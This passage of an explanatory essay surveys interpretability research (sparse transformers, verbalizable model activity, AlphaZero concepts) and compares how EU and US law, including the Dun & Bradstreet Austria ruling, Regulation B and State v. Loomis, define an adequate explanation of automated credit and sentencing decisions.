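Researchers at OpenAI have another worry, that such diagrams may partly reflect the features researchers chose and not just what the network does. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, therefore trained networks to be easier to read from the start. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest networks. Each unit then had only a few connections to follow.

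They trained the networks on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of parts that could still do it. These sets, called *circuits*, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with the same overall performance.

In one task, the network had to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. One unit responded to any opening mark. Another gave a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. An attention component used the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text. The complete circuit had 12 parts and 9 connections. It still worked when the researchers froze every other part of the network at its average value, and the network did badly when they disabled only the circuit.

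The second circuit determined whether the network ended a list with one bracket or two. It averaged a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so the network should treat a long nested list (a list inside another list) as a simple one. For example, a simple list with 1 opening bracket among 10 symbols gives an average of 0.1, while a nested list with 2 opening brackets among 40 symbols gives only 0.05. Gao and colleagues tested this prediction, and the network did fail on long lists, as did ordinary networks of similar ability that nobody had taken apart.

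*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that in transformers where most weights are zero, a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can each be explained separately, far more than in ordinary networks.

These networks are a promising answer to the complaint that nobody can write the list, but so far only for easy tasks. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, spending about a day on each. Their networks are very inefficient to train and run, and the researchers have had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. For a given size, removing more weights also makes a network less capable. The researchers have some preliminary results from linking a sparse network to an ordinary one to help explain the ordinary one. A bank's network would be far smaller than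 a language model, so size might be less of an obstacle, but the bank would still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a network it could read.

### What a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of their own activity language models can report. They used several of Anthropic's models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated how a small change in the model's internal activity would affect its chance of producing that word, either immediately or later. They averaged this over 1,000 texts to get one direction of change for each word. If the activity points strongly in the direction for "orange", the model is disposed to produce "orange" in a suitable context.

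In one experiment, researchers told a language model to silently work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The copied sentence contained no numbers, but "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the readout from successive layers.

Only a small part of the activity has this form. At any moment, no more than about 25 words are noticeably active, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model's reports depend on this part. They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped part of its representation of that item for the corresponding part of another item's. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when they swapped only the part that the word directions could capture, and in 5% when they swapped the rest with equal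 strength. The 5% effect disappeared when they prevented the swapped activity from spreading into the part that the word directions capture.

Variation measures how much activity there is, and a lot of that activity may be routine, so we can't conclude that 90% of the model's reasons are beyond words. With the verbalizable part suppressed, the model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. The method also looks for concepts named by a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, so it can miss a concept such as "debt ratio" even if the model could explain it in a sentence.

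People may also be able to name a factor that the model uses but cannot report. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in the past tense and asked it to predict the next word. Its prediction fit the tense, but "past" did not appear in the readout. The word did appear when they asked the model when the events took place. The model used the tense in both cases, and an ordinary reader could have identified it.

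If a bank used a language model to assess loans, the postcode might influence a refusal through activity that the model cannot put into words. The model would leave the postcode out of its explanation without concealing anything, much like the students who said that their mothers used Tide. Repeated questioning might not reveal the postcode's influence.

Most of this evidence comes from one company studying its own models. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired the comparison with a "workspace", discuss the findings from outside the company in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They had several exchanges with one of the researchers before writing it, and the researchers' report changed partly in response to their questions, so their commentary is an informed review, not an independent replication. Hugging Face's blog post *J-Space*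 reproduces a small example on a model that anyone can download.

### Chess concepts without a name

The features in Claude 3.5 Haiku were easy to label partly because the model had learned from human writing. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without human games, so some of the concepts it uses may have no human name. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract such concepts and teach them to people.

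Researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position with a worse line it had searched. They used convex optimization to find a pattern of activity in the network that was stronger along the better line. They kept a pattern only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions and it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

Four grandmasters then took part in a study with three phases. In the first, they chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts. In the second, they saw what AlphaZero would have played in such positions. In the third, they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's move more often in the third phase than in the first, by 6 to 42 percentage points, but they did not learn one of the concepts.

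These scores are encouraging but weak evidence. A gain of 6 points takes only one more correct answer out of 16, and there were only four players. Comparing scores before and after also can't fully separate learning a concept from getting used to AlphaZero's style of play.

If the grandmasters learned, they learned from examples, not definitions. Each concept was already listable in a technical sense, because the researchers could write down the numbers that define it and calculate how strongly any position shows it. It was still what-opaque in Boge's terms, because one cannot tell from those numbers what the concept is about. After the second phase, a grandmaster might recognise a concept well enough to find the right move but still be unable to explain the choice to a student.

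The same approach might help with *q*, the unnamed quantity in the bank's network. A credit expert who studied 50 invented applications with a high *q* and 50 with a low one might learn to recognise what distinguished the two groups, and perhaps find a name for it. Once *q* had a name, the applicant could dispute whether it described her and whether it had anything to do with repaying a loan.

### What remains unexplained

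The multiplying networks and the chess concepts suggest that when people say nobody can state a system's reasons, sometimes nobody has found the right words yet. But these two cases may not generalize far. Schut and colleagues filtered out every concept that a weaker program could not learn, so the grandmasters never saw the ones that were hardest to teach. Modular arithmetic has exact answers and a theory developed over centuries, but there is no comparable theory of who will repay a loan.

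Researchers can sometimes find out what an unexplained remainder does, and so how much it matters, by removing it. In Nanda and colleagues' adding network, the five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in the output scores. When the researchers replaced the network's scores with those from their formula, the error fell. The other 5% was noise, at least for this task, so the explanation didn't need to include it.

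The error nodes in a language model are harder to dismiss, because the researchers need them to make the replacement match the original. Some may contain concepts that a larger set of features would pick up. Some may be faults in the replacement, and others may reflect real computation that has no short description, like the bank's patternless table. Failing to find a short description of an error node doesn't show which kind it is.

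Lindsey and colleagues' most consistent finding was how complex the model is, even on simple prompts. They think only an overwhelmingly large diagram could describe its mechanisms faithfully. If every item in that diagram had a name, the model would be like a far longer version of the 5,000-line card, and whether to call it opaque would depend on whether length alone is enough. But the error nodes have no names, so they are like lines on the card that give a number of points with no description.

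An investigator with such a card can learn more from finding a factor than from failing to find one. If she finds a pattern for certain postcodes in the bank's network, suppresses it, and sees a refusal turn into an acceptance, she has good evidence that the pattern affected the decision. If she finds no such pattern, it may still exist in one of the card's blank lines. Lindsey and colleagues similarly warn that their own method, if used to check whether an AI system is safe, would be quite likely to miss the computations that matter.

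## What courts and regulators accept as an explanation

A borrower who is refused a loan can't search the bank's network for a postcode pattern. She depends on what the law requires the bank to tell her, or on a regulator or court that can see more than she can. Lawmakers therefore had to decide what counts as an explanation, and those in Europe and the United States have chosen differently.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

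The leading European case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her creditworthiness as too low.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people who face a fully automated decision demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Here the operator made the decision and the agency only supplied a score. But the CJEU had already held, in a 2023 case about another agency, SCHUFA, that a score counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

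Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the score. The agency had told CK only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it went to court claiming that trade secrets protected the rest. In October 2019, the Federal Administrative Court found that this information did not let her understand how the agency had arrived at her score. The decision became final, but the agency supplied nothing more. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, ruled that the agency had done enough, so CK sued again.

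The Vienna court that heard CK's case also noticed that the information she had received, including a score, showed that her credit standing was very good, yet the operator had refused her for poor credit standing. The agency had apparently explained something other than what produced the refusal.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court listed the minimum that the agency should disclose:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
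- the mathematical formula for the score
- the value she received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when a formula treats everyone from 30 to 39 alike

For the bank's short card, this would fit on half a page.

The expert also wanted CK to see a list of the scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the disclosure. If the list included each person's data, it could expose the bank's secret postcode penalty. Anyone could apply the published formula, see that some people's recorded scores were exactly 10 points too low, and find the reason by comparing their addresses.

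### A formula is not enough, and complexity is no excuse

The CJEU interpreted the GDPR as giving CK a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The agency has to provide it in a concise and intelligible form, so it can't merely send a complex formula or describe every step in detail. But the complexity of the calculation doesn't release the agency from the duty to explain.

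The bank therefore couldn't explain the refusal by sending the applicant its 5,000-line card, nor could it refuse to explain because the card is too long. Philosophers dispute whether length alone makes a system opaque, but the bank would owe her an explanation either way.

The CJEU said the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which the bank could give in one sentence to the applicant with the short card.

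A short counterfactual may exist even for the 5,000-line card, where at least 70 factors would have to change together to reverse the decision. The CJEU referred to changes in a person's data, and one fact about a person can affect many lines. If a higher salary would have raised 100 lines by nearly a tenth of a point each, the bank could truthfully tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with that salary. The bank would have to rerun the card with different data to find such a fact. If no single fact affects enough lines, there may be no short counterfactual, and the CJEU did not say what a company should do then.

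The CJEU derived all this from the purpose of the right to an explanation. The GDPR allows people to contest automated decisions, and they can't do that effectively without understanding the reasons. The CJEU's press release likewise states that an explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

A true statement can fail this test. The bank could tell the borrower with the postcode penalty that she would have got the loan if she had missed no payments, but that statement gives her no way to challenge the penalty. The CJEU also requires that people can understand which of their personal data the company used. An address is personal data, so a bank that left out the postcode would presumably break the rule even if the rest of its explanation was true.

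The CJEU held that the agency must explain why its actual assessment of CK differed from the good score it had reported to her. If the agency had failed to send her the profile it made for the operator, she could also demand it under her right to see her own data.

### Showing the workings to a judge

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would expose its trade secrets, or other people's data, must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides case by case how much the person may see.

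The Vienna court called such an arrangement a "black box" in its questions to the CJEU. This fits the definition used here, because the judge would know the formula and CK would not.

A judge who has the formula and other people's scores can also look for factors that a company hasn't admitted using. The Vienna court worried that companies could supply false information if nobody could check it. CK can't tell whether the agency's explanation is true, but a judge with that material can. The judge may need an expert's help, though. The Vienna court had to ask an expert what the agency should disclose, and the agency's formula was probably simpler than a large neural network.

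The CJEU only interprets EU law, so the Vienna court still had to apply the ruling to CK's case. By then, more than five years had passed since the 2019 decision in her favour. The judgment mentions only two things the agency had told her about how it rated her: a score and the statement about equal weighting. This is far less than the law required, but one case that went to court doesn't show what credit agencies usually supply.

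### The AI Act's right to an explanation

A bank may be able to avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions by having a loan officer make a real decision, with the score as one consideration. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers many such cases. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with its latest amendments marked, contains the current text.

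The bank owes this explanation even if it bought the system from another company. But the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so people in CK's position would still rely on the GDPR. A scorecard whose points employees chose by hand would probably not count as an AI system, even if it had 5,000 lines, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

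It is not entirely clear when people can first use Article 86. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed parts of the AI Act but not Article 86, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026, along with most of the Act. However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems listed in the Act's third annex. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules that classify those systems as high-risk won't apply until 2 December 2027. The National Law Review includes credit assessment among the postponed uses. The most natural reading is that a refused borrower has to wait until December 2027, although someone could argue that borrowers can use Article 86 now because the list already exists.

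The amended Act generally covers a high-risk system that was in use before the rules start only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private bank that keeps its old system unchanged may therefore never owe its borrowers an Article 86 explanation. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

### Principal reasons in the United States

Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, they must give specific reasons, including the principal ones. A lender can't just tell an applicant that she failed to reach the required score, so "your total was −7" would not be enough.

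The regulation sets no number of reasons, but according to its official commentary, giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal one. It must name such a factor even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. The commentary gives the age of a car as an example.

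But lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. The commentary accepts "length of residence" in place of "too short a period of residence". A notice with that wording would be short and faithful but misleading under the real credit score that gave more points to people who had lived at their address for less than six months. A woman refused after seven months would probably conclude that she had moved too recently, but if she waited another year, she would score even lower. From a counterfactual of the kind the CJEU suggested, she would at least learn that she could have got the loan two months earlier.

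A lender with a scoring system also has to decide which reasons are the principal ones. Under the commentary, it can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, using the average of either applicants who only just passed or all applicants. The table applies both methods to the refused applicant with the short card, using invented averages.

| | Years in the job | Missed payments | Debt ratio |
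|---|---|---|---|
| Her points | +8 | −30 | −35 |
| Average of people who just passed | +12 | −12 | −48 |
| Average of all applicants | +16 | −6 | −30 |
| How far she is below those who just passed | 4 | 18 | not below |
| How far she is below all applicants | 8 | 24 | 5 |

Under the first method, the bank would cite her missed payments and perhaps her time in the job. Under the second, it could add her debt ratio. Both notices would satisfy the commentary, but the first would omit her debt ratio, even though lowering it to 28 would have got her the loan. She can't undo a missed payment, so the debt ratio might be the most useful of the three factors for her to know.

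The duty to give reasons works best when a few factors matter much more than the rest. A lender that automatically refuses bankrupt applicants can give bankruptcy as the reason, however complicated its system is for everyone else. With the 5,000-line card, however, any four lines together account for at most 0.4 of the 7 points the applicant lacked, so citing four would be accurate but nearly useless. The bank could instead group the lines and cite "spending", but US regulators have objected to reasons that are too broad.

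### Two circulars that no longer stand

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, published two circulars on how these duties apply to newer systems. The first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), covered credit decisions made with complex algorithms. The CFPB said that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons whatever technology they use. It said a lender couldn't lawfully use a model for credit decisions if the model was too complicated or opaque for the lender to give such reasons, and that not understanding its own model was no defence. A commentary on JD Supra, a legal news site, noted that lenders were also responsible for models they bought from others.

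The CFPB also said in the circular that lenders who explain a model by approximating it from outside must be able to check whether the approximation is accurate, and that this may be impossible for less interpretable models. This requirement is stricter than Zerilli's view that an explanation can be highly idealised as long as it predicts well.

The second circular, 2023-03, concerned the sample form in Regulation B, which lists common reasons for lenders to tick. The CFPB warned that a lender can't tick the nearest reason if it doesn't reflect the real one. For example, if a lender refused someone because of what she bought or where, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. The bank with the 5,000-line card would have had difficulty following this guidance, because a heading such as "spending" might be too broad, and the card had too many individual lines to list, each with too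 little effect to matter.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 in a single notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), and now lists them in *Withdrawn Guidance*. It withdrew dozens of other documents at the same time (Krieg DeVault, *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*), many of which had nothing to do with algorithms. So the withdrawal isn't evidence that the CFPB had changed its mind about whether a complex model can be explained.

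The withdrawal also didn't change the Act or Regulation B, which still require specific and accurate principal reasons. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, suggests that firms document how their policies match the law rather than the withdrawn guidance. It adds that state regulators, plaintiffs and courts may have adopted some of the CFPB's positions. A court could still conclude from the regulation's wording that a lender must not use a model if it can't state the reasons for the model's decisions, but no current circular contains that prohibition.

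The 2023 circular suggests that the CFPB thought some lenders relied too heavily on the sample form. It doesn't show how many did, or how often the reasons on real notices match the factors that decided the case.

### A secret score in a Wisconsin courtroom

Credit law requires lenders to name the factors that mattered most. Eric Loomis received less of an explanation when a Wisconsin judge sentenced him in 2013. Prosecutors had linked him to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a report in which COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned this rating and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

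In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he couldn't check whether his COMPAS scores were accurate, because the company that makes COMPAS, then called Northpointe, kept its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his challenge. It reasoned that he could check the information behind the scores for mistakes, since it came from public records and his own answers to a questionnaire. But the court ruled that judges can't let the scores determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that they must give other reasons that support the sentence. Reports that contain the scores must also carry written warnings, including one that the company has not disclosed how it weighs the factors.

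Loomis could therefore contest the entries but not how the company used them. A borrower in his position could prove that she had missed one payment, not two, but she couldn't find out that the bank deducts 15 points for each missed payment, let alone that it penalises her postcode.

The Wisconsin judges didn't know how COMPAS worked either. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a separate opinion that this was a significant problem. When the judges asked how the tool worked, lawyers for both sides had few answers. Under the later ruling in CK's case, COMPAS's developer would have had to disclose its trade secrets to a court before anyone decided how far to protect them.

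Requiring other reasons is also a weaker safeguard than it seems. The sentencing judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. He may have been right, but people often misjudge what influenced them, and a judge can sincerely give good reasons for a sentence that a score made longer.

### Recovering a factor from outside

Although COMPAS is secret, the news organisation ProPublica obtained and published scores and records for thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker used this data in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020) to work out how COMPAS uses age.

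They assumed that age adds its own amount to the score. If so, the lowest scores at any age should belong to people with almost nothing else against them, and should mostly reflect age. Suppose, with invented numbers, the lowest score is −1 at age 20, −2.5 at 30, −3 at 40 and −3.2 at 50. The age component would then fall quickly at first and more slowly later, whereas a linear component would fall by the same amount every decade.

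Rudin, Wang and Coker found that COMPAS scores do not seem to depend linearly on age, although the company's description of its formula implied that they do. After the researchers subtracted the nonlinear age component, the scores did not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history. ProPublica had concluded from the same data that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Rudin and her colleagues blamed the disagreement on ProPublica's assumptions about age, which nobody outside the company could check.

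The reconstruction is incomplete. It assumes that age contributes separately, and the public records lacked many of the defendants' answers to the questionnaire. The researchers therefore called the age component a hypothesis. Their evidence that the dependence on age is not linear is stronger than their evidence for any particular curve.

In *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply in the same journal, company researchers Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza said that critics had misdescribed the tool. The company, now called equivant, had already objected in 2018 to the common claim that COMPAS predicts reoffending from 137 factors. It said that most of these are questions that assess people's needs, such as help with housing or addiction, and that the risk assessment has only six inputs.

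If that is correct, the risk score is much closer to the bank's short card than to its 5,000-line one, and Rudin's figure of more than 130 factors applies to the questionnaire, not the score. A judge who had the formula could settle the question in an afternoon. Without it, specialists with data on thousands of people could recover part of one factor and still disagree with the company about how many others there are.

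### Complete, short or contestable

None of these authorities requires a complete list of factors. They differ more over what someone should be able to do with a partial list.

| | GDPR, after CK's case | US Regulation B | AI Act, Article 86 | *State v. Loomis* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the person gets | The procedure and principles, in concise form | The principal reasons | The system's role and the decision's main elements | The score, the entries and a warning |
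| Must it match what actually decided the case? | Yes | Yes | Not stated expressly | The person can check only the entries |
| Must it show how a factor counted? | Enough to understand and contest the decision | No | Not stated expressly | No |
| Do trade secrets limit it? | Sometimes, after a court or authority has looked | They don't excuse omitting a principal reason | Other laws may restrict it | Yes |

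The GDPR standard is the most demanding, because an explanation must be both short enough to understand and informative enough to support a challenge. Both conditions may be hard to meet for the 5,000-line card or a neural network. The US rule is easier to apply, since a lender can comply by naming a few factors, but the applicant may not know which way each one counted. The Wisconsin court mainly protected Loomis against wrong entries, such as a clerk's typing mistake, and that protection doesn't help if the formula is bad.

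The credit rules are stricter than the philosophers about factors a decision-maker doesn't admit to using. Under Regulation B, it doesn't matter whether the bank thinks of the postcode as a reason. The borrower lost the loan because of the postcode penalty, so the penalty was almost certainly a principal reason, which the bank had to disclose. A notice that omitted it would be wrong even if the loan officer didn't know about the penalty because it was in software the bank had bought.

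However, she would first have to find out that the bank also penalises her postcode, and a notice that cites only her missed payment looks the same whether it does or not. In Europe, she could ask the data protection authority to inspect the formula. In the United States, a lawsuit might force the bank to disclose it, but she would need some reason to suspect the bank before suing.
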